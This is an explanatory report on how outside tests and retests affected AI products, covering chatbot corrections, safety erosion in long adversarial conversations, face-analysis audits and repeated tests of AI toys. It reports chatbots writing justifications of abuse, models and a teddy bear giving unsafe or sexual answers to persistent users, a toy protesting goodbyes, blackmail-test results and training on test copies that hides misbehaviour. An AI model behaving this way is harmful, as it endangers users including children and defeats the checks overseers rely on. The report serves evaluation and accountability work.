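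Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on close copies of the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the model's blackmail rate was near zero, but that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. Anthropic was also evaluating its own products, though it had little reason to invent a result that makes one of them look worse. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

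Most of the experiments used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the models could not have learned about them from the internet. Campaign groups have the same problem, because the prompts they publish may end up in the training text of later models. A good score on those prompts then means less, even if nobody at the company meant to train on them.

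### Corrections within a conversation

People who get a harmful answer from a chatbot often tell it so, and the chatbot usually apologises. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested whether such corrections affect later conversations. In December 2025 they sent 1,600 prompts to each of six commercial models, asking for short messages that justified abusing a woman online or through her devices. Four models refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 142 of the 1,600 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 54.

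After each of these answers, the researchers told the model that the answer was harmful and possibly illegal, and the model agreed every time. They then repeated the original prompts in new conversations with the models.

| Model | Failures at first | Failed again the same day | Failed again after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 | 140 |

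This is roughly what one would expect, because a complaint inside a conversation doesn't change the underlying model. The result is still a useful warning to journalists, who might take a chatbot's apology as a sign that the problem is fixed. The figures also show that failures can be stable when nobody repairs them. If a group reruns its exact prompts after a week and most of the failures have gone, luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for models like these. Lyu and colleagues used the models through the interface for software developers, with no memory between conversations, so consumer apps might behave differently.

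In 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the victim, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was the user's wife or partner as when she was a stranger or acquaintance, and Claude complied 10.8 times as often. The researchers chose the pairs mainly from scenarios that had already produced failures, so the ratios may not hold for such requests in general. But a company that tested its fix only on messages about strangers would overestimate how well the fix worked.

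Lyu and colleagues also put a short warning before the prompt, saying that the request fell under European law on violence against women and that a justification of abuse would count as harmful. With the warning, the six models, four of which had almost never refused before, refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests. A company could add a similar warning to its system prompt within a day. The researchers did not test the warning on harmless requests, so nobody knows whether the models would also have refused to help a woman describe what her partner had done.

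### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and researchers have seen the same effect in AI toys. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this effect in three openly available models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate classifier judged every reply.

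At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply, the range was 38% to 61%. By the 51st reply, the deepest point tested at 101 messages in, it was 15% to 44%. The 15% figure came from Google's Gemma model on the medical request, where safe answers had already dropped from 85% to 38% by the sixth reply.

Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline. A long conversation also contains repeated requests and the model's earlier concessions, and they kept counting replies after the first unsafe one. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as milder over time, while the replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the earlier conversation affected the replies. The study used two requests, three fairly small models and no human judges, so it is better evidence that the problem exists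 than of how large it is in a product like ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training and "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company also checked for overcorrection and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

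The summaries also complicate retesting. If a group uses the same account for every test, summaries of its earlier conversations might make the chatbot more cautious than it would be with a new user.

### Several layers at once

Laboratory studies usually change one thing at a time in a model whose workings the researchers can inspect, whereas companies change several things in a product that outsiders can't inspect. After the flattery episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt and restored the old model, then promised better training, revised system prompts and more guardrails in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Outsiders could compare the old and new system prompts only because someone had extracted them from ChatGPT and the software developer Simon Willison published the differences. OpenAI later conceded that it had said too little about the update in its release notes.

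Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a restriction that weakened certain answers without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reversed the decision after criticism. While such a restriction is in force, a tester could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for a limit of the model.

How long a fix lasts and which products it reaches depend on what part of the system the company changed. If OpenAI fixes a failure by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the next rewrite of that prompt could undo the fix. A toy maker that builds on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its toy might never get the fix. Further training of the model would reach the toy too, once its maker moved to the new version.

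Outsiders can sometimes work out roughly where a company made a change by running the same prompts in the chatbot's app and through the developer interface, which normally leaves out the app's system prompt. If only the app has improved, the company probably changed the app's system prompt or a filter in the app. If both have improved, the cause could be further training or a filter that covers both, and outsiders can't tell which from this test.

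## Follow-up audits of face analysis products

Outsiders have rarely repeated a test of a commercial AI product to see what its maker changed. The best-measured case began in 2016 as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT. Her own struggles with face-detection systems inspired it, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini also founded the League, which campaigns on AI bias, so the project was both academic research and advocacy.

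The software guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female, a task called gender classification. News reports often confuse this with face recognition, in which software compares photographs to work out who someone is.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classification products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) sold to software developers. Two leading collections of test photographs were of little use for comparing groups, because 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru instead assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest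 types as "darker". The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was 45% female and 46% darker-skinned.

They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
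| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall error rates, which ranged from 6% to 12%, would not have known about these differences.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have caused the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of both skin types. Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman in that group correctly, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Skin colour alone may not explain the errors either, as Face++ hardly ever misclassified darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the companies' training photographs might have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

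Gender Shades was disclosed much as security researchers disclose software flaws, with the companies told before the public. On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with all company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings, with names, on 9 February 2018. The companies therefore had 52 days to respond before the findings became public, a week more than CERT/CC normally allows software vendors. When Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks after the article, IBM already had a new version of its product, and she also reported how that version performed.

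### The 2018 retest

In August 2018 Buolamwini and another researcher, Deborah Raji, ran the same benchmark again on the three named products. They also tested two products that *Gender Shades* had not covered, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019, *Actionable Auditing*).

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
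|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but they were already close to zero. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate on every product. Microsoft's new version misclassified about four of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the benchmark, while IBM's still misclassified one in six.

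Amazon's and Kairos's products performed in 2018 much as the named companies' products had in 2017. Both products classified every lighter-skinned man correctly but did badly on darker-skinned women.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs as the original audit, and even IBM's drop in error rate is far too large to be chance variation in a group of 270. Some improvement would have been likely anyway if the original researchers had picked these companies for their bad scores, but they chose Microsoft and IBM largely for their market share, and Megvii to see whether a product developed in Asia would perform differently.

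The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also had particular reasons for choosing them, since police were using Amazon's software and Kairos had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. With only five companies, the three named ones would take the top three places one time in ten even if naming had no effect and the ranking were random.

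Kairos was also a poor example of an unexposed company, since it knew about the audit. Its chief executive said that Kairos released a new algorithm in October 2018, inspired by the research, according to *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* in the trade publication Biometric Update. If so, the audit affected a company it had not named, but too late for the August test. The gap in the table would then partly reflect how quickly the companies responded.

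The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit caused the changes. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. A company could present a planned upgrade as a response to criticism for publicity, but IBM released its new version the day before Buolamwini presented the paper, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Microsoft also had an unusual reason to listen, since Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when the paper came out. The audit very probably led both companies to make their changes sooner and to focus them on darker-skinned women. Megvii said almost nothing about the audit in English, so the evidence that it responded to the audit is mainly the timing of its changes.

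It is less clear how much the fixes helped on photos outside the benchmark, because a company could have tuned its product to the benchmark itself. Raji and Buolamwini wrote that nobody had shared the benchmark with any company before the retest, although it is listed as available for download in a footnote to the original paper. Even without downloading it, an engineer could have collected the same kind of portraits from the six parliaments' websites.

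IBM built its own replica of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's retest found 17%. The rates differed at least partly because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The 17% error rate suggests that IBM had not tuned its product closely to the portraits in the test. Microsoft's and Megvii's errors fell almost to zero, so it is harder to rule out that those companies tuned their products this way. Testing on a second balanced set of faces would have settled this, and Raji and Buolamwini recommended such a test for future work.

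The portraits were also easy to analyze because people faced the camera in decent light. The retest came only eight weeks after Microsoft's and Megvii's updates, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

### Members of Congress and the confidence threshold

A month before that retest, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition's face recognition function. The ACLU lawyer Jacob Snow (2018) describes the test in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into the software and searched them for every member of Congress. In the test, which cost $12.33, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested.

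Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 of the 28 false matches, where one would expect five or six. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than 2% of the time. The result also depends on whose faces are in the arrest photos, though the same is true of a police search.

Rekognition gives each pair of photographs a similarity score out of 100% and reports a match only above a threshold. The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company advised police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, gave the figure as 99% in a blog post. Amazon reran the test on a larger dataset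 and reported no misidentifications.

The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had raised its recommended threshold from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours. It also pointed to a 2017 guide to finding people in arrest photos, which Amazon had written with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The guide set the threshold at 85%.

Amazon was right that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but it also discards some true ones. A slide from the Washington County sheriff's office shows a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a threshold of 99% would have hidden. The sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo in early 2019, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Amazon was answering its critics by citing a 99% threshold that its customers did not have to use. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined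 by Its Only Known Police Client* reports that, according to Amazon, police who ignored that figure were not using the software irresponsibly.

The ACLU's setting was therefore stricter than the sheriff's practice. The sheriff's office said it treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. The ACLU's test showed how often the software would suggest the wrong person, but it didn't measure how often those suggestions would lead to arrests.

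Amazon gave much the same answer to Raji and Buolamwini in January 2019, again citing the 99% threshold for police work. That threshold applies to matching one face with another, but the two researchers had tested gender classification.

### The government's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software that developers submit. According to Raji and colleagues, these tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after *Gender Shades*. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) presented NIST's first results of this kind. It lists the studies of gender classification among the reasons for the work, along with a Georgetown University report on police use and several studies of face recognition itself. *Gender Shades* was therefore one of several influences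 on the new measurements.

NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, a much larger scale than any campaign group could manage. It counted false positives, where an algorithm treats two people as the same person, and false negatives, where it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common among people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men. But some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database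 had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps were not inevitable.

Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, which it had not tested. The people citing it turned out to be right that many face recognition algorithms had a similar problem. But the complaint matters more for judging the companies' responses, because gender classification and face recognition use different algorithms. The better scores in the 2018 retest therefore don't show whether Microsoft, IBM or Megvii had improved at recognising people.

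NIST has kept measuring these differences. Its *FRTE Demographics* lists another report from 2022 and a table of how error rates vary by age, sex and race, which NIST last updated in March 2025. This ongoing test is probably the most durable result to which *Gender Shades* contributed. Vendors still care how they do in NIST's tests generally. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, advertised its top performance in NIST's latest test of database searches.

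The table covers one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face, whereas a police search compares one face with many. Grother and colleagues found that differences in one-to-one tests usually, but not always, appeared in one-to-many tests, so a police department can't rely on the table alone. They advised anyone who runs such a system to test the algorithm on their own photographs.

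### The 2020 sales pauses

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, IBM announced it was leaving the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until the United States had a federal law regulating it.

These concessions were much bigger than a new version of a product, and they had many possible causes. The ACLU had been campaigning against Rekognition for two years. In May 2018 it published an investigation of how Amazon marketed the software to police, and the next month it delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures. That same month, 19 groups of investors wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, and employees asked him to stop selling the software to police. By the time of the concessions,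 several cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, had restricted or banned government use of the technology, and NIST had published its results six months earlier.

Amazon held out through all of this and then changed course within weeks of the protests, so the protests are the most likely trigger. The audits probably influenced what the companies did once the protests put pressure on them. Shareholders had cited *Gender Shades* in a letter to Amazon, and several civil rights groups and Senator Kamala Harris had cited it in letters about face recognition. If the protests had come in 2016, before any of these tests, people might not have asked a cloud-computing company to act.

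Error rates can't have been the deciding factor, because IBM and Microsoft had already reduced theirs, at least for gender classification, yet they went further than Amazon did at first. The pauses applied only to these three companies, so police could still buy from specialist vendors.

### Wrongful arrests and the officer's part in them

At least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, had been linked to face recognition errors by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One man spent 17 months in custody and took two years to clear his name. The true number could be much higher, since a suspect may never learn that police used the software. Without a count of searches, it is also impossible to tell from these cases whether the technology is becoming safer.

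The Federation reports that face recognition still makes more errors on some groups, including Black people, women, East Asians and older people, but considers how people use the software a key part of the problem. Officers may, for instance, search with a grainy photograph. Shops have made similar mistakes. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used software that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl.

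Investigators often use face recognition with no threshold, as the Washington County sheriff did. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong. Grother and colleagues point out that every such search produces candidates, so differences in the algorithm's false positive rates no longer matter. The result depends on how well the officer judges the candidates, and the researchers cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. No correction to the algorithm would fix this, and neither *Gender Shades* nor the retest was designed to detect it.

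### When outside audits change conduct

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because it led companies to change their products. Birhane and colleagues judged that AI audits seldom do this. They avoided favoring successful audits by collecting academic audits whether or not they had led to changes. They also looked at audits from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. Outside auditors often lacked access to the systems they studied, and could face retaliation or attacks on their methods once they published. The dispute over Amazon's threshold was a fairly mild example of such an attack.

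Raji and colleagues studied audits in established fields such as finance, food and environmental protection, and concluded that an audit needs a clear standard, an auditor whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays, access to the system, and some requirement to publish or act on the results. *Gender Shades* had a clear measure, the companies did not pay for the audit, and anyone could access their systems through the developer interface, but nothing required the companies to act on the results.

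Raji and Buolamwini think the companies were instead responding to competition. Earlier audits had often kept the companies anonymous or examined only one, whereas *Gender Shades* named three rivals, none of which would want to be the last to respond. The ACLU's test fits this explanation, because it named only Amazon, which disputed the method. But Microsoft could address the findings of *Gender Shades* by improving its product, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway, while Amazon could satisfy the ACLU only by giving up customers. That difference in demands seems at least as important as the number of companies named.

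Deborah Raji is an author of the follow-up audit and both reviews, so the three are not independent assessments. But auditors have little reason to exaggerate how often audits fail, which makes the reviews' less favorable findings about audits easier to believe.

Many critics of face recognition object to treating accuracy as the goal at all. After *Gender Shades*, IBM compiled a more varied set of training faces from photographs on Flickr, without the consent of the people in them. Raji and colleagues recount that Clearview AI, another face recognition company, advertised that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by the ACLU's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected its photographs. A more accurate product may also be used more. If a police department makes 1,000 searches a year and 20 of them point to an innocent person, an algorithm that halves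 the error rate would cut that to 10. But if officers trust the new algorithm more and make 3,000 searches, there would be 30.

Accuracy still matters. For the same number of searches, fewer errors should mean fewer innocent suspects, and the people for whom the software worked worst would benefit most. But the ACLU was asking for a moratorium on police use, and a more accurate Rekognition would have made that harder to win.

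## Repeated tests of AI toys, 2025 to 2026

The consumer group PIRG has tested toys with built-in chatbots more often than anyone has retested face analysis software. It first included these toys in its annual toy report in November 2025, then examined them again that December and in November 2026. In between, it looked at how AI companies decide who may build on their models. PIRG wants AI companions kept away from young children, so these tests are advocacy-led. They also show the state of one toy maker's fix after a year.

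### Kumma, November 2025

Murray and colleagues bought four toys for the 2025 report but couldn't test one of them, Robot MINI, because it didn't stay connected to the internet long enough. The other three were Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the AI model of the same name; Miko 3, a $199 robot with wheels and a screen; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picked another model on a website.

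The researchers asked the toys about sex, drugs and violence, and about where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, in both short exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided adult topics. Grok, with the user's age set to 5, said only where to look for plastic bags, and Miko 3 said only where to look for bags and matches. Kumma, which had no age setting, gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. When the researchers switched it to a model from Mistral, it also explained how to strike a match.

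The toys differed much more in long conversations. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and kept introducing ones the researchers had not mentioned. Grok continued to refuse. Miko 3 could barely be tested this way because it forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most. Its short memory made it a duller companion but also protected it from the gradual approach that worked on Kumma.

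PIRG also objected that Miko 3 sometimes protested when a researcher tried to leave, and once replied that it would feel "very sad". It objected too that Grok listened and recorded whenever it was on, and several times joined conversations not addressed to it.

OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require business customers to "keep minors safe", that it offers them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers had to use the tools.

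### A week off sale

PIRG's report came out on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys. About a week later, Kumma was back on sale and offered newer OpenAI models, so the suspension had apparently ended. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) describes changes that FoloToy made after an internal safety audit.

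FoloToy did more than theories about reputation would have predicted for a small company that few parents had heard of. But its supplier, OpenAI, had a great deal of reputation to lose. OpenAI's own monitoring had either missed Kumma's behaviour or not led to action, but a published report led to action within a day.

PIRG retested the bear for a follow-up report on 11 December and found that its behaviour had improved. Landymore recounts in *Toys With Emotions* that PIRG also tested the Smart AI Bunny from Alilo, an educational toy company, in the same round, and that the bunny too discussed sexual topics in detail. Alilo told NBC News that it was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process".

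The bunny is only a partial comparison for Kumma. PIRG had not named Alilo in November, so the bunny's failure suggests that AI toys in general had not become safe in those four weeks. But nobody had published a test of the bunny in November, so there is no baseline for measuring how much an unexposed toy would have changed. The 2018 retest of face analysis products also lacked earlier published results for Amazon and Kairos.

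### Signing up as a toy maker, March 2026

If OpenAI had treated Kumma as a sign of a wider problem, it could have started checking every customer that wanted to put its models in a toy. PIRG tested whether the leading AI companies made such checks by signing up for developer access. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers needed little more than an email address and a credit card, and built test chatbots for an imaginary teddy bear in about 15 minutes. PIRG also found more than 20 toys that appeared to run on models not meant for children.

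According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, PIRG concluded that AI companies do little to police what paying developers do with their models. In *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, an email to PIRG's supporters, Park (2026) objected to AI companies leaving child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

OpenAI says it monitors use, so it may still check a developer who registers easily. The bear existed only as a test and never talked to thousands of children, so it would give OpenAI's monitors little to find. A stricter sign-up form might also achieve little, because a toy maker can describe its product as something else. But OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy had dealt with only one customer, and four months after the Kumma story, a developer could still get access to a model and build a children's character on it before anyone had looked at the result.

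### The second annual test, November 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) gives most of the findings, and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026) adds those on Miko 3.

| Toy | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy Kumma | November: sexually explicit in long chats; said where to find knives, pills, matches and bags. December: better behaved | Cut off inappropriate talk, even in long chats |
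| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | December: discussed sexual topics in detail | Sexually explicit again; said where to find knives, bleach, batteries and bags |
| GoLabs AI Panda | New to the tests in 2026 | Sexually explicit; listed ten places to find knives; explained how to light a match |
| Miko 3 | November: said where to find matches and bags; protested at goodbyes | Protested less often; parents could switch the chatbot off |
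| Curio Grok | November: refused most questions; listened whenever it was on | Still listened whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | New to the tests in 2026 | Listened whenever it was on; took photos even in a mode meant to prevent it |

The bunny and the panda both got worse as conversations went on, the same way Kumma had failed a year earlier. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". That wording doesn't show whether Alilo had tried a narrow patch, a broader one that didn't work, or nothing much.

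Kumma's improvement has now lasted a year. The bear also improved in long conversations, where it had originally done worst, so FoloToy did more than block a few phrases. PIRG has an incentive to keep Kumma as its cautionary example, which makes its favourable result easier to believe.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. FoloToy might have added a filter, or the newer OpenAI models might simply have been better at refusing. Because owners can choose the model, an improvement specific to one OpenAI model would disappear if a parent selected another, whereas a filter run by FoloToy would protect every bear. Testing Kumma on each model it offers would help distinguish these explanations. The reported improvement also concerns inappropriate conversations, so it is less certain that the bear has stopped telling children where to find knives.

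It is unknown whether any improvement in the bear carried over to FoloToy's other toys, because PIRG didn't test them. Tests of Curio's toys give some reason to doubt it. Curio's Grok refused to answer most of PIRG's questions in 2025, but Murray and colleagues mention a New York Times article in which a friend of the reporter got a different Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns. The friend questioned the toy more aggressively than PIRG had questioned Grok, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

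Lessons from the tests spread poorly between companies. PIRG first tested GoLabs' panda a year after newspapers had reported that an AI bear would talk about sex, knives and matches, and the panda talked about all three. GoLabs' engineers could have found this out in an afternoon by asking their own toy the published questions.

PIRG had also named Alilo, and both companies announced a review, but only FoloToy's toy passed a year later. FoloToy had briefly lost its supplier and its sales, while Alilo's bunny was still available the following November, with a chatbot that cost $4.99 a month. FoloToy's penalty may explain the difference, as penalties seemed to with OSHA's press releases, but two companies are too few to establish that, and FoloToy may just have had better engineers.

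Companies responded less to the complaints about privacy than to the complaint about sexual talk. Curio's rocket still listened whenever it was on, a year after PIRG objected. FoloToy could improve Kumma remotely because the toy's model runs on servers, so bears already sold presumably improved too. But making a toy record only while a child holds down a button, as Kumma does, may require a new design, which would help only future buyers, as with the Corvair.

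Remote changes can also undo a fix. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may be different by February. Someone who reads that Kumma passed in 2026 has to trust that FoloToy will not later switch it to a cheaper model.

### A harsher score from Common Sense Media

PIRG never published a failure rate, but Common Sense Media did when it tested three toys in January 2026: Miko 3, Bondu and Grem, another Curio toy. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that the group advised parents to keep AI toys away from children under 5 and to use extreme caution up to the age of 13.

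Miko 3 was one of the better toys in PIRG's tests, both before and after Common Sense Media's assessment. The groups probably disagree because PIRG focused mainly on explicit or dangerous answers, whereas Common Sense Media also counted emotional attachment and data collection as risks.

Curio replied that it supports clearer industry standards and independent evaluation, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). Miko told Newsweek in December 2026 that PIRG's latest report had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails, and that it beat general-purpose AI models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks. Miko is using a campaign group's test as an advertisement, which gives it a reason to keep passing. Its benchmark results would be more useful if outsiders could run the benchmarks.

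Demand for AI toys persisted despite the bad publicity. In a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, which Common Sense Media commissioned in December 2025, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering buying one. A toy maker could reasonably have concluded that the scandal would pass.

### Shops, Mattel and the new laws

The retailers first responded by removing individual products. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported on 21 November that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. Wingfield (2026), in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*, names the GoLabs panda and Alilo's bunny, but also suggests that the three retailers had stopped selling new AI toys altogether. Walmart made a narrower claim to Newsweek, that it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements.

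NBC News had meanwhile run its own tests and found that a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the cat after NBC contacted them, while Amazon went on selling it. Removing one toy at a time, like a narrow patch, leaves other AI toys on sale. When more than 150 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November, they counted about 50 or more other AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age setting as 16 to 18.

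By 2 December, Amazon had removed most AI toys for children, according to Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that led the campaign. Amazon now requires brands to get approval and meet extra safety and privacy standards before selling such toys. eBay had not taken similar steps. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks" and that Amazon had not explained how approval would work.

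The brands Amazon removed included Alilo and GoLabs, but also Miko and Curio. So for now, a company whose toy had improved and one whose toy had failed twice both lost their Amazon sales. That weakens the incentive to fix a toy, unless Amazon's approval process lets improved toys back in. FoloToy was not on Fairplay's list. In 2025 it sold Kumma through its own website, where Amazon's rules don't apply.

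Approval could become an ongoing test if Amazon repeats it whenever a toy gets a new model. Checking each brand only once would miss the kind of change that Pendley describes.

PIRG can't take sole credit for Amazon's decision. It came within three weeks of NBC's investigation, the coalition's letter and a new law in New York, and shortly before a Californian law was due to take effect. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once that law applies. Faced with bans in two states, Amazon might have found it simpler to remove the toys everywhere. But PIRG says Amazon removed dozens of toys that PIRG or NBC had identified, so the tests probably influenced which toys Amazon removed.

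California's law pauses the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's pause runs for five years from 22 February and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Both laws apply to products from many companies at once, a reach that publicity had failed to achieve. They apply even to toys that have been fixed, and they don't remove toys already in homes. The coalition had asked retailers to warn existing owners and offer refunds.

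Mattel, which makes Barbie, had announced a partnership with OpenAI earlier in 2025. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that, after PIRG's first report, Mattel said its first products with OpenAI would not be for children under 13. By late December it had delayed its plans, according to Combs. The timing is consistent with a reaction to Kumma, but companies postpone products for many reasons. In March 2026, two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mattel and other toy makers for possible deceptive marketing, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026).

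### How much a few conversations can prove

PIRG's researchers held open-ended conversations and chose the topics themselves. In one chat with Kumma, they brought up the word "kink", which they conceded a child was unlikely to do. They wanted to see how the bear would respond once the subject had come up. That is a fair test, but it doesn't show how often children would get such answers. Murray and colleagues also warned that the toys gave different answers to the same question and that the published replies were only a sample.

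This randomness affects passes more than failures. One explicit conversation is enough to show that Alilo's bunny can have one. A clean conversation with Kumma shows much less. If a toy fails in a share f of long conversations, and the conversations are independent, then:

chance of seeing no failure in n conversations = (1 − f)ⁿ

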